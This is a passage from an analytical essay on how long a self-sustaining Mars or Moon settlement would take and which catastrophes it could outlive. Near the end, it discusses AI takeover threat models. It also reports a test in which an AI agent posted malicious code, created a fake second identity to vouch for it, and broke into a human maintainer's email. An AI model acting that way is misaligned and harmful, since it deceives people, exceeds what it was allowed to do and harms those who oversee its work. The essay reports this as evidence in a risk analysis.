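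Whether this works depends on making chips locally. In Metzger and colleagues' model, lunar factories make 90 per cent of the electronics in the third generation, 95 in the fourth, 99 in the fifth and all of it in the sixth. These percentages are targets they put into the model, so it does not show that robots could reach them. When they ran the model without local chipmaking, the mass launched from Earth grew exponentially along with the industry.

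Metzger and colleagues also assume optimistic manufacturing rates. At the speed of the commercial printers available when they wrote, a generation of machines could take ten years. Turyshev recalculated the output of the first set of machines as 24.5 tonnes a year on their main assumptions, and 2.2 tonnes with slower printers, less sunlight and a fifth of the parts failing inspection. The next set would weigh about 19 tonnes, so it would take nine months to make at the higher rate and eight and a half years at the lower. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting parts in printed moulds, which would be faster. They leave out the cost of developing the technology and of paying the operators on Earth. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that developing the industry and running a lunar outpost alongside it would take less than 30 per cent of the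 combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station.

In the 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, the research organisation Forethought argued that once AI could do all the thinking, robot factories on Earth could double in number about once a year with existing physical technology. According to *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles* (Rochefort, 2026), Musk predicted in September 2026 that industry on the Moon and Mars would grow much faster than that until it reached natural limits. He said of the lunar factories, "It's going to happen," according to *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*.

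Whether industry can double in a year depends on how much each tonne of it produces:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per tonne of plant − retirement rate

If 5 per cent of equipment wears out each year, industry can double yearly only if each tonne of plant makes about 0.74 tonnes of new plant a year. Turyshev's example of a single plant weighs 123 tonnes with its power supply and makes 100 tonnes of products a year, or 0.81 tonnes per tonne of plant. It would double in about 11 months if it could copy itself, but it makes only one family of products and relies on imported inputs. His full settlement has 15,000 tonnes of industrial equipment and makes 1,810 tonnes a year, or 0.12 tonnes per tonne. If settlers put all of this output back into industry, their industry would double in about ten years. They might run the machines harder than he assumes, and AI might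 design better ones, but to double every year, a complete industry would have to make about six times as much per tonne as his does.

Growing from 3,000 tonnes of equipment to the 30 million tonnes that a city of a million people needs takes about 13.3 doublings. That is 13 years at one doubling a year, or 133 years at one a decade.

### What robots would have to show

Metzger and colleagues expected robots to reach the equivalent of a mouse's intelligence by 2030 and a human's by 2050. AI models are ahead of that schedule in abstract reasoning, but robots that make and repair equipment are less advanced. Carmakers have begun to use humanoid robots for repetitive jobs such as carrying parts, in factories that people design, supervise and repair. Operators on the ground use a robot called Dextre to replace 100-kilogram batteries on the outside of the International Space Station. In July 2026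 the European Space Agency reported retrieving the fourth metal sample from its 3D printer on the station. In a NASA experiment on Earth, three robots took about 100 hours, spread over several weeks, to assemble a structure about a metre in size from identical units. Turyshev finds no demonstration of a group of robots that can maintain itself.

The most convincing evidence that robots could replace the missing population would be a factory that took in only rock, air, water and power and produced a working copy of itself, including its chips and measuring instruments. Engineers could test this on Earth, where mistakes are easier to fix, before adapting the factory to Martian conditions. The test would need to cover several generations of equipment, because a new factory can run for years on the parts that came with it. Products that require very demanding chemistry, especially medicines,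 would need the same test.

The parts would also have to be reliable enough. Turyshev gives an example in which 2 per cent of parts have a dangerous defect and inspection catches 99 per cent of those. A batch of 1,000 accepted parts would have a 19 per cent chance of containing at least one defective part. To bring that chance below 1 per cent, inspection would have to catch more than 99.95 per cent of defective parts.

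The robots would have to work with very little human help. If each of 100 robots got stuck once a day and took a person half an hour to fix, operators would spend 50 hours a day on them. At that rate, the 100,000 robots in Metzger's larger case would need more than 6,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Operators could control robots on the Moon from Earth, since signals take only about 2.6 seconds to go there and back. But the lunar industry would then depend on labour from Earth, which a catastrophe there would cut off along with the ships. Signals between Earth and Mars take about 3 to 22 minutes each way, so robots on Mars would have to handle most problems alone.

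Robots would also have to repair one another after failures that affect many of them at once. In Turyshev's example of two robots that can each fix the other, cutting the repair time from 48 hours to 6 makes it eight times less likely that both are out of action together. When he includes shared faults, such as a software bug or a broken charging station, it becomes only 1.4 times less likely. A settlement that relied on thousands of identical robots running the same software would be exposed to such faults.

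If robots passed these tests, the need for workers would no longer set the minimum population. People would still have to raise children and care for one another, which is half the work in Salotti's settlement, but a few thousand residents might be enough, or even a few hundred, depending on how much genetic diversity they wanted. Their survival would then depend on the robots' computers, which would need a steady supply of new chips. Chips are among the hardest products for a settlement to make.

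## Estimates of the lead time

Musk expects a city on Mars to take a little over 20 years. Other forecasters say a century, and some refuse to give a date. They disagree partly because "settling Mars" can mean four different events. The first is a landing, probably without a crew. The second is a permanent outpost, where crews overlap so that the base is never empty. The third is a large settlement, with thousands of permanent residents who still depend on supplies from Earth. The fourth is a self-sustaining settlement, which marks the end of the lead time.

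### From first arrival to permanent base

Explorers have reached other hostile places long before anyone lived there.

| Place | First people arrive | Unbroken occupation begins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Pole | 1911 | 1956 | 45 years |
| Earth orbit | 1961 | 2000 | 39 years |
| The Moon | 1969 | Not yet | 57 years so far |

Engineering explains only part of these gaps. Nobody had a use for a base at the South Pole until scientists wanted one in the 1950s, and the United States landed on the Moon six times and then stopped funding the missions. SpaceX says it wants a settlement, so it might move faster, but wanting one is not enough. Mars One, the Dutch venture whose life-support plan failed in simulation, first announced a crewed landing for 2023. EBSCO's *Colonization of Mars* says the venture hoped to raise the money from donors, investors, sponsors and perhaps a reality television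 show. It went bankrupt before launching anything.

No permanent base has become self-sufficient without a deliberate effort either. Argentina has kept people at its Orcadas base, on an island off Antarctica, since 1904. Families have lived at another Argentine base, where a baby was born in 1978. Every Antarctic station still brings in its food and fuel, as the International Space Station does after 26 years. These cases are only weak evidence that self-sufficiency is impossible, because nobody has tried to achieve it there and an international agreement bans mining in Antarctica. They do show that a base can last for a century without becoming less dependent on outside supplies.

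Most cities also depend on outside goods, as a commenter points out about New York and a Chilean village in Antarctica on the prediction-market page *Will there be a permanent population in Antarctica before a semipermanent population*. Another commenter rightly replies that people in the ruins of New York would have far better chances of feeding themselves. The difference would be even greater for Mars, where survivors could not even breathe outside.

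### The longest chain of steps

Some of the work towards independence can go on in parallel, and some cannot start until other work has finished. Turyshev turns this into a lower limit:

earliest completion date = today + duration of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another

Two jobs of 10 and 25 years take 25 years if they can run at the same time, and 35 if the second has to wait for the first. Shortening a job that isn't on the longest chain of dependent jobs doesn't change the completion date.

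For Mars, the first steps are refuelling in orbit and an uncrewed landing. Musk hopes for the landing within five or six years, which would require a launch by early 2031. If robots then test the equipment for half a year, the first crew would arrive 2.9 years after that launch by Turyshev's calculation, at about the end of 2033. If the tests last a full Martian year, the crew would arrive in early 2036.

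Settlers would next need shielded homes, reliable farms and a maternity hospital before the first planned birth. Ten years would be quick for this, and would put that birth in about 2044. The next stage can't be sped up. A generation takes about 25 years to grow up and have healthy children of its own, so doctors could not see that happen before about 2069. If they waited for 300 children to reach adulthood, the date would move to between 2077 and 2087.

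Industry would grow in parallel with the first chain of steps. Suppose that the settlement also has its first 3,000 tonnes of working equipment by 2044. At the pace in Turyshev's example, reaching the 30,000 tonnes that 1,000 people need would take 13 more years, until 2057. Whether industry is ready before or after the children have grown up depends on how far beyond 1,000 people the settlement has to grow.

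All these dates assume success at the first attempt. Turyshev treats a first crewed expedition to Mars within 10 to 20 years as an optimistic possibility, and 2033 is only seven years away. His range would delay the whole schedule by 3 to 13 years. Schedules with many steps also tend to slip. If ten steps each had an independent 90 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten did would be about 35 per cent.

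Work toward a settlement could start sooner on the Moon. NASA hopes to land astronauts there in 2028, and Turyshev thinks that durable outposts supplied from Earth are plausible within 10 to 20 years. But children would take as long to grow up on the Moon as on Mars, in less than half of Mars's gravity, and the Moon is short of carbon and nitrogen. The earlier start therefore shortens the time to an outpost much more than the time to a self-sustaining settlement.

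### How long growth takes

Once a settlement works at a small scale, it may have to grow. If it grows at a steady rate, the time needed is

years = ln(final size ÷ starting size) ÷ growth rate

where ln is the natural logarithm. Size can mean residents or units of capacity, such as tonnes of working equipment. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 is a thousandfold increase, and ln(1,000) is about 6.9.

| Growth a year, after replacing what wears out | Tenfold | Thousandfold |
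|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 years | 691 years |
| 5% | 46 years | 138 years |
| 7% | 33 years | 99 years |
| 10% | 23 years | 69 years |
| Doubling | 3.3 years | 10 years |

The 7 per cent row shows how fast industry would grow in Turyshev's reference settlement if it put all its output into building more industry. The rates are net of wear, so a settlement whose factories add 10 per cent to its equipment each year while 5 per cent wears out grows at only 5 per cent. It needs 138 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with 69 if nothing wore out.

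Growth rates on Earth suggest that even 5 per cent a year is ambitious without new kinds of machinery. The American economy has averaged between 3 and 4 per cent a year over two centuries. China managed about 10 per cent for three decades while it could sell to and learn from the rest of the world, and no country has kept that up for 69 years. Output on Earth differs from equipment on Mars, and a settlement that receives cargo can grow faster than its own factories allow. But to become independent, the settlement must stop relying on imports, and by then its own factories must make every product the ships used to bring.

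People multiply more slowly than machines can. The world's population grew fastest in the 1960s, at a little over 2 per cent a year. At that rate, 1,000 settlers would take more than 300 years to become a million through births alone. A city of a million this century or next therefore has to consist mostly of immigrants, and its date depends on how quickly ships can carry them there.

The required size matters as much as the growth rate. If robots did most of the work and 5,000 people were enough, a settlement of 1,000 would only need to grow fivefold, which takes 32 years at 5 per cent a year and 16 at 10 per cent.

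### Musk's forecasts

In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, Musk estimated that a self-sustaining civilisation on Mars would take 40 to 100 years. The figure follows from his schedule of 20 to 50 launch opportunities, which span about 41 to 105 years from the first departure to the last. The estimate starts at the first departure and includes no time after the last one for settlers to finish building their industries or raise children to adulthood. If the first ship left in 2031, the last would leave between 2072 and 2136.

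In February 2026 Musk gave much shorter times. The Space Review quotes his post that SpaceX could build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in under ten years, "whereas Mars would take 20+ years". According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority*, his reason was that SpaceX can launch to the Moon every ten days. That gives nearly 80 launch dates to the Moon for each one to Mars, which should speed up work on landers, power plants and digging machines.

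Frequent launches do not speed up the slowest steps. A child born on the Moon would not grow up within ten years, so nobody could know by then whether people can raise healthy families there. The ten-year forecast can only be about a settlement that still depends on supplies from Earth, even if its factories are growing. The 20 years for Mars are barely enough for one child to grow up, and only if that child were born soon after the first landing.

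His record on nearer dates can be checked.

| When he spoke | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Cargo ships land on Mars in 2022, people in 2024 | Starship first flew in 2023 |
| March 2024 | Starship on Mars within five years | Deadline is March 2029 |
| 2024 | Five uncrewed ships go to Mars in 2026, crews in 2028 | No ship left in 2026 |
| May 2025 | Even odds of a Mars launch in late 2026 | No ship left |
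| February 2026 | First flights to Mars in five to seven years | Open |
| July 2026 | Astronauts on the Moon in two to three years, a Mars landing within five, tens of thousands of people on the Moon in about ten | Open |
| December 2026 | Starship on the Moon in late 2028, uncrewed landing on Mars in five to six years | Open |

SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* compares the plan for five ships in 2026 with the new wait of five to seven years. Foust's *Musk says SpaceX focus is on the moon rather than Mars* (2026) reports the forecast of even odds and notes that Musk had dismissed the Moon as a "distraction" a little over a year before he made it the priority. That forecast was more careful than the rest, and it wasn't wrong just because the event didn't happen. 卜's *马斯克曝光SpaceX最新蓝图* reports the July forecasts, and Kommersant reports the December ones.

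The March 2024 forecast will probably fail as well. The next good launch window is around the turn of 2029, and a ship that left then and took six months to cross would arrive after the deadline.

The target date for the first Mars landing was five years away in 2017 and still five or six years away in December 2026, so it has moved back by about a year for every year that has passed. Dates for the Moon have moved too. In February 2026 SpaceX was aiming for an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027, according to *SpaceX Backburners Mars Expedition for Self-Growing Moon City*, a reprinted Reuters story. If Musk's date of late 2028 refers to the same landing, the target moved back by about 20 months in ten months.

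SpaceX has still made progress. In 2017 Starship was a set of drawings, and it has since made 15 test flights and reached orbit. The company also forecasts near-term dates more accurately. In June 2026 it told investors that it expected Starship to begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year, and Starship did so on 28 September. SpaceX's forecasts seem to become reliable once the hardware exists and only the last step remains, but almost every step toward a city on Mars remains.

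Some people correct Musk's forecasts by multiplying them. Kalshi, a prediction market, quotes the view that he is "always wrong by two or three times". That fits his 2017 forecast of a first landing in five years, which will have taken at least 14 even if the new date holds. The same correction would turn his 20 years for a Mars city into 40 to 60. But a multiplier taken from rocket development is a poor guide to steps that Musk has never tried, such as maternity care in low gravity.

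### Other estimates

The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell allows more time, expecting sizeable, self-supporting towns on Mars in roughly 50 to 100 years, according to *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* (2019). The article itself is more doubtful and stresses the possible effects of low gravity on health and fertility. Dartnell's range overlaps with Musk's from 2017, but Dartnell did not derive his from a shipping schedule.

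Robert Zubrin, the aerospace engineer who founded the Mars Society, is often cited as an optimist. In *The Case for Mars* (1996), he argued that a crew could land within about ten years of a decision to go, using equipment of the time and making the fuel for the return trip on Mars. He treats exploration, building a base and settlement as separate phases, and the ten years covers only the first landing, so it isn't comparable to another person's estimate of a century for a self-sustaining city.

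Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, planned an enthusiastic book about space settlement but changed their minds while researching it. *A City on Mars* (2023) recommends waiting until scientists know much more about reproduction and closed habitats and governments have settled the law, then going in large numbers. It gives no date. Following this advice would delay the start of settlement but might not add much to the total lead time, because the animal experiments and habitat trials the Weinersmiths want are already part of the longest sequence of required steps.

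In the title of a 2019 paper, the philosopher Konrad Szocik asks whether humans should and could go to Mars and answers, "Yes, but not now and not in the near future". He is discussing crewed missions in general, including visits, so he must consider a city even more premature.

The physicist Tom Murphy is more sceptical than any of them. In an interview on his blog, Do the Math (2025), he guesses that engineers have demonstrated perhaps 0.1 per cent of what living off Earth would need, and wonders whether the true figure is a hundredth of that. His percentage is not a measurement and cannot be converted into years. He says he would be partly persuaded by a colony that supported itself for decades on Mount Everest or ten metres under the sea. This is a fair test, because both places have Earth's gravity, plenty of water and help close by. The longest serious trial of a sealed habitat with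 people in it, Biosphere 2, lasted two years and needed extra oxygen.

Turyshev, who has done the most detailed engineering work, says that independence "cannot yet be dated". He thinks that, given sustained funding and access to flights, outposts with local supplies of a few materials and experiments with rotating habitats are reasonable aims for the next 10 to 20 years. Broad local industry would take several decades more, and he expects both continuous occupation of Mars and industry there in that later period. He warns against inferring a date from a working 3D printer, a high share of local manufacture or a long flight by healthy adults, because none of them tests whether a population can renew itself and its equipment.

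### Forecasting platforms

In November 2025, 626 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores the accuracy of people's predictions, gave a 40 per cent chance of a yes to the question Pshyeah (2018) posed in *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?* Earlier versions of the question's page showed 60 per cent in October 2024 and 52 per cent in January 2025, with a range of 30 to 77 per cent in the January version. The word "sustainable" is weaker than "able to live without Earth", and forecasters may have interpreted it differently.

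Metaculus forecasters expect the early milestones much later than Musk does. In October 2025, the page for Kostas (2022), *When will the first tourist land on Mars?*, showed a median of January 2044 for the first human landing. In November 2024, the Metaculus median for a settlement lasting one year on the Moon was August 2040, four years after the latest date implied by Musk's current estimate for a city there. That forecast came before SpaceX shifted its focus to the Moon, so the median might be earlier today.

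These medians can be checked against the chain. If people first landed on Mars in 2044 and had their first planned children ten years later, one generation would be complete in about 2079, leaving 21 years before 2100 to finish any missing industry. Forty per cent therefore looks high for a settlement that needs nothing from Earth, unless one expects robots to build very quickly, but reasonable for a large settlement that still receives supplies.

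Forecasts for the near term differ widely. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Kalshi traders gave SpaceX less than a 20 per cent chance of sending people to Mars by 2030, while the forecast on a Metaculus question (Greg 2016) was 0.1 per cent in November 2025 for people landing there before 2030. The lower figure is much closer to the truth, because a crew would have to leave at the turn of 2029 to arrive in time, and that is the earliest SpaceX hopes to send even cargo. Betting markets often overprice unlikely events because few traders want to lock up money for years to earn a small return.

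A market on the play-money site Manifold, *Will over 1000 people live permanently outside Earth's atmosphere by 2050?*, stood at 43 per cent in July 2025. It had only 86 traders, and it counts people in low orbit as well as on the Moon and Mars, whether or not they could survive without support from Earth.

The table puts the main estimates side by side, with the event that each one dates.

| Forecaster | Estimate | Event | Basis |
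|---|---|---|---|
| Zubrin, 1996 | About 10 years from a decision | First crewed landing | Existing rockets, fuel made on Mars |
| Musk, 2017 | 40 to 100 years from the first ship | Self-sustaining city on Mars | 20 to 50 launch opportunities |
| Dartnell, 2019 | 50 to 100 years | Self-sustaining towns on Mars | Expert judgement |
| Metaculus, 2025 | 40% by 2100 | "Sustainable" presence off Earth | 626 forecasters |
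| Musk, 2026 | Under 10 years for the Moon, over 20 for Mars | In effect, a large supplied settlement | Frequency of launches |
| Turyshev, 2026 | No date | Self-sustaining settlement | Missing evidence on births and industry |

### What AI could and could not shorten

The shortest estimates depend on AI because it could speed up industrial growth, which would save more time than any other change. AI systems could design factories for Martian conditions, control the robots that run them and plan around breakdowns. If these robots made industry double every year, as Musk and some researchers expect, a thousandfold increase would take 10 years instead of 138.

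AI could also shorten the ten years of preparation before the first births, by producing better designs that need fewer trials and by getting more information from each animal experiment. But faster analysis helps only where analysis is the slow step. In one of Turyshev's examples, an AI system diagnoses a fault in one hour instead of eight, and the repair is finished in 11 hours instead of 18. If the repair needs a part that takes 30 days to arrive, the same system cuts the total from 738 hours to 731, a saving of less than 1 per cent. Faster diagnosis would therefore help a settlement with a good workshop much more than one that has to wait for ships.

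Some durations don't depend on intelligence. Ships would still have to wait for launch opportunities, and children would still take about 20 years to grow up. Testing whether a settlement can go ten years without imports takes ten years. Engineers can speed up the aging of a seal or a bearing in a laboratory, but they can't do this with a whole settlement. Computer models of pregnancy in low gravity might one day replace some of the waiting, but scientists would first have to test them against real pregnancies in low gravity.

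AI could remove the generational wait by speeding up the engineering needed to build a large rotating habitat, where children could be raised at Earth's gravity.

Capable machines might also weaken the reasons for sending people. A trader on the Manifold market argued that artificial general intelligence would make astronauts "almost redundant" for exploring space. Robots could do the mining, science and building without the farms, hospitals and several metres of soil overhead that people would need. A company that wanted only the products of lunar industry would not send people, so that industry could grow very quickly without bringing a self-sustaining population any closer.

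### A conditional range

The table combines the chains into a range of lead times for Mars. It assumes an uncrewed landing in 2031, a crew at the end of 2033, and the first planned births and first 3,000 tonnes of working industry in 2044. It also assumes 30 tonnes of equipment per resident and 25 years for one generation. The 5 and 10 per cent cases use the 13 years in Turyshev's example as the time until industry can support 1,000 people.

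| Residents needed | Growth of industry | Industry large enough | One generation complete | Lead time from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Doubling yearly | 2050 | 2069 | 43 years |
| 5,000 | 10% a year | 2073 | 2069 | 47 years |
| 5,000 | 5% a year | 2089 | 2069 | 63 years |
| 1,000,000 | Doubling yearly | 2057 | 2069 | 48 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10% a year | 2126 | 2069 | 100 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5% a year | 2195 | 2069 | 169 years |

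The date in the fourth row depends on how long it takes to transport a million people. Even on Musk's shortest schedule, which uses 20 launch opportunities starting in 2033, the last of them would not arrive until about 2074.

If every step works and somebody keeps paying, the lead time is therefore between about 45 and 170 years. The short end requires either robots that can run a complete industry or proof that a few thousand people can. Without them, a century is a more sensible planning figure than 45 years. In the best case, with yearly doubling, 5,000 residents and children raised at Earth's gravity from the start, nobody would need to wait for a generation to grow up, and the lead time could fall to about 25 years. That is close to Musk's 20 years, but it assumes no failed landings, bad harvests or missed launch opportunities.

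The range has no firm upper limit. If the first children did not grow up healthy, the 25 years would start again. If nobody found a way to make chips and medicines in a small economy, the settlement would not become self-sustaining, however much steel and glass it produced. If funding stopped, as it did for Apollo, each year without it would add a year to the lead time.

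## Which catastrophes a settlement would outlive

Even a finished settlement would protect humanity only against disasters that it outlived. Its conditional survival is the product of two chances:

conditional survival = chance that the settlement escapes the catastrophe × chance that it then lives on without Earth

To outlive a catastrophe on Earth, a settlement must escape the catastrophe itself and then survive without supplies from Earth. If the chance of escaping is 70 per cent and the chance of then surviving alone is 60 per cent, the settlement has a 42 per cent chance of outliving the catastrophe. Local farms and factories mainly improve its chance of surviving alone. Its chance of escaping depends mostly on how the catastrophe spreads. Smoke, ash and falling rock stay on Earth, but germs and weapons can reach a settlement by ship, and software can reach it by radio.

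### How likely each catastrophe is

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The table gives his estimate for each threat beside a judgement of how a self-sustaining settlement would fare.

| Threat | Ord's estimate, 2020 | Could it kill everyone on Earth? | Would it reach the settlement? | When is the danger greatest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
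| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Only a very large one | No | About the same in every century |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Very unlikely | No | About the same in every century |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Unlikely | Only if the war spread | Any time, especially in a crisis |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Very unlikely | No | Late this century and beyond |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Very unlikely | Perhaps the Moon, hardly Mars | Any time |
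| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Possibly | Possibly, with passengers or by design | From now on, as the tools spread |
| Hostile AI | 1 in 10 | Yes | Probably | The coming years and decades |
| Unforeseen human-made threats | 1 in 30 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Ord's figures are judgements, and he warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. They also include catastrophes that leave people alive, so the chance of extinction is lower than his figures. In a 2024 talk he said the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the news on pandemics and AI was mixed.

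His total for all natural disasters is 1 in 10,000, less than a thousandth of the overall risk. Adding natural pandemics, nuclear war and climate change brings this to a little over 1 per cent of the overall risk. A settlement would therefore be most certain to outlive the threats that are least likely to end humanity.

Other forecasters give lower numbers but a similar ranking. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 1 per cent. Both groups ranked AI as the largest single danger, at 3 per cent for experts and 0.38 per cent for superforecasters. They disagreed most about engineered germs, which the experts put at 1 per cent, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure.

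### Asteroids, volcanoes, war and climate

The low estimates for natural disasters rest on humanity's long record of survival. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used that record in a 2019 paper in *Scientific Reports*. If natural causes had a constant chance *m* of wiping out the species each year, then

chance of surviving *T* years ≈ e^(−*mT*)

Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If *m* were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so *m* is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance would be 10 per cent, so *m* is probably below that too, or less than about 1 in 870 per century. The longer record of the genus *Homo* gives a probable limit ten times lower, close to Ord's figure.

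This bound covers natural threats that nobody has identified, since our ancestors survived those too. The record could be biased towards survival, because if humans had died out, nobody would be here to calculate the bound. The three researchers modelled this effect and found that it was unlikely to change the result much. The bound doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, engineered germs or AI, which our ancestors never faced.

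A Mars settlement would escape any asteroid or comet impact on Earth. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of them is on course to hit Earth this century. The largest known asteroids that cross Earth's orbit are no bigger than the roughly ten-kilometre one that killed the dinosaurs, and people with stored food would have better prospects than the dinosaurs did. Deflection is becoming possible. NASA's DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid in 2022 and shortened its orbital period around a larger one by 33 minutes, though Turyshev cautions that the method's success depends on the object and on how early astronomers find it. Comets from the outer solar system are harder to deflect because they may give only a year or so of warning.

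A supervolcanic eruption would fill the upper atmosphere with particles that dim the Sun and ruin harvests for years. A 2018 estimate puts such eruptions about 17,000 years apart on average, or a chance of roughly 1 in 170 per century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for an existential catastrophe therefore implies that about one in 60 of these eruptions would cause one. People with stone tools and no stored grain survived the second most recent, at Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago.

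Stoner's example of a nearby supernova, which he expects to threaten both planets, is weaker than it looks. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an exploding star this century at 1 in a billion. Most of the harm would come from damage to the ozone layer, which shields crops and people from ultraviolet light. Settlers living under several metres of soil and growing food under lamps would not depend on an ozone layer.

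By Ord's estimates, nuclear war is ten times as likely as all natural disasters combined to cause an existential catastrophe, but it would probably leave many survivors. Climate modellers estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, because soot would block sunlight. Australia and New Zealand would still have enough food in most of their simulations.

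Soot from a nuclear war on Earth would not harm a city on Mars, but the war might spread there. A rocket that can land 100 tonnes of cargo can also carry bombs, and a small explosion is enough to empty a pressurised building of its air. Mars has some protection because a weapon would take months to arrive, and the war might be over by then. The Moon is only three days away, and an enemy might well treat a lunar base as a military target if its owner also launched military satellites, as SpaceX does for the United States. Sabotage through the software that runs a settlement's air plant could be faster still.

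The settlers might also fight one another. A war on Mars need not coincide with one on Earth, as Gottlieb rightly says, but a war on Earth would make fighting in the settlement more likely at a time when nobody could send help. The settlers would come from the countries at war, and some would hear that the other side had killed their families.

Climate change on Earth would not affect a self-sustaining settlement on Mars. The worst effects of warming would come late this century and afterwards, so it is one of the few threats slow enough that a settlement could be established in time. But even a much hotter Earth would still have air, water and full gravity. Turyshev argues that a distant refuge should be compared with protected food production on Earth, which would help people in the affected regions far more.

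### Pandemics

A natural pandemic is unlikely to kill everyone, because a germ needs living hosts to spread, people vary in their resistance, and some live where few travellers go. Isolation protected American Samoa during the influenza pandemic of 1918. Its governor kept ships away, and nobody there died of the disease. A ship brought it to neighbouring Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the people.

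The journey to Mars would act as a quarantine. Smallpox usually shows itself in about 12 days, and COVID-19 in about five, so an infected passenger would fall ill long before the end of a 180-day crossing. Settlers could then isolate the ship's passengers from the settlement. A three-day flight to the Moon is shorter than the incubation period of either disease, so a lunar city would need to isolate every arrival. Some pathogens could still reach Mars, because HIV can go unnoticed for years and anthrax spores can survive for decades on cargo.

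Engineered germs are more dangerous than natural ones because an attacker could design a disease with a long symptom-free period, release several diseases at once, or infect the settlement on purpose. In 2024, biologists warned about "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and crops might be as vulnerable as people. A settlement would have only a few kinds of crop, everyone would breathe recycled air, and it might not be able to make a new vaccine.

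A germ that killed everyone on Earth would also have to reach island villages, Antarctic stations and submarine crews, either because it spread so well or because somebody kept releasing it. The settlement would therefore face a far worse threat than a typical pandemic, and its success in keeping out ordinary diseases would be weak evidence that it could keep this one out.

If a settlement needed cargo, turning ships away would leave it short of essentials, and letting them land might let in the disease. Some of the ships might also carry refugees, including the settlers' relatives. A self-sustaining settlement could turn ships away without running short. This is one way independence from imports improves both of the chances that make up conditional survival.

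### AI: how soon, and how deadly

AI is the largest risk on Ord's list. In a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25 per cent chance that things will go "really, really badly", a broader category than extinction.

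The shortest time scale comes from Paul Christiano, who developed a widely used method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He warned an audience in Toronto in November 2026 of a "high risk" that AI systems would take over within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He called the odds of this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year if the industry doesn't slow down.

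Part of his case is that training rewards a model for scoring well, which is different from making it want what its users want. Field relates his example of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public site. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second identity to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email. The incident is evidence that a system can deceive people and act outside its test, but it doesn't give a probability of takeover, which remains Christiano's own judgement.

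Researchers who worry about AI disagree about when the danger will arrive. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) describes a November 2026 discussion about whether a rapid acceleration of AI progress will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040. This disagreement matters less for settlement than for AI policy, because a self-sustaining city on Mars is likely to take 45 to 170 years, and even 2040 is much sooner than that.

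Takeover is also different from extinction. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would make the important decisions, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, either in the transition or because Earth became unlivable, but he does not say that everyone would. According to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo expects extinction by default because AI could pursue its goals better without people.

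### Whether AI would follow people to Mars

The argument that Mars offers no refuge from AI starts with a system that has defeated every government on Earth. Such a system would control the planet's factories and launch sites, or be able to rebuild them. Since people could reach Mars with those factories, a more capable system could too. The settlers would be few and would depend on machines to survive, and a single command might switch those machines off. The system might not need to travel, because the settlement would probably already be running AI from Earth to control its robots, air supply and power.

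*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes a well-known conversation about this argument, though its details are uncertain. In this account, Musk told Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, at SpaceX's factory in 2012 that a Mars settlement might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might surpass people and decide to get rid of them. Musk soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on its work.

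In Isaacson's account, Hassabis does not mention AI reaching Mars, but other accounts say he did. Fox News' *Elon Musk boasts accomplishments, slams critics at New York Times event* repeats a report that Hassabis warned Musk that AI would go with the settlers and destroy the colony. In a 2025 interview covered by UnHerd (2025), the investor Peter Thiel quoted Hassabis as saying, "you know my AI will be able to follow you to Mars." According to Thiel, in 2024 Musk stopped believing in Mars as a political refuge and concluded that there was "nowhere to go".

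Musk's statements only partly fit this story. In spring 2023, long after the conversation with Hassabis, he was still wondering aloud to Isaacson whether people could build a colony on Mars before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth. He called getting to Mars "far more pressing" than before. SpaceX also made the insurance argument to investors in 2026.

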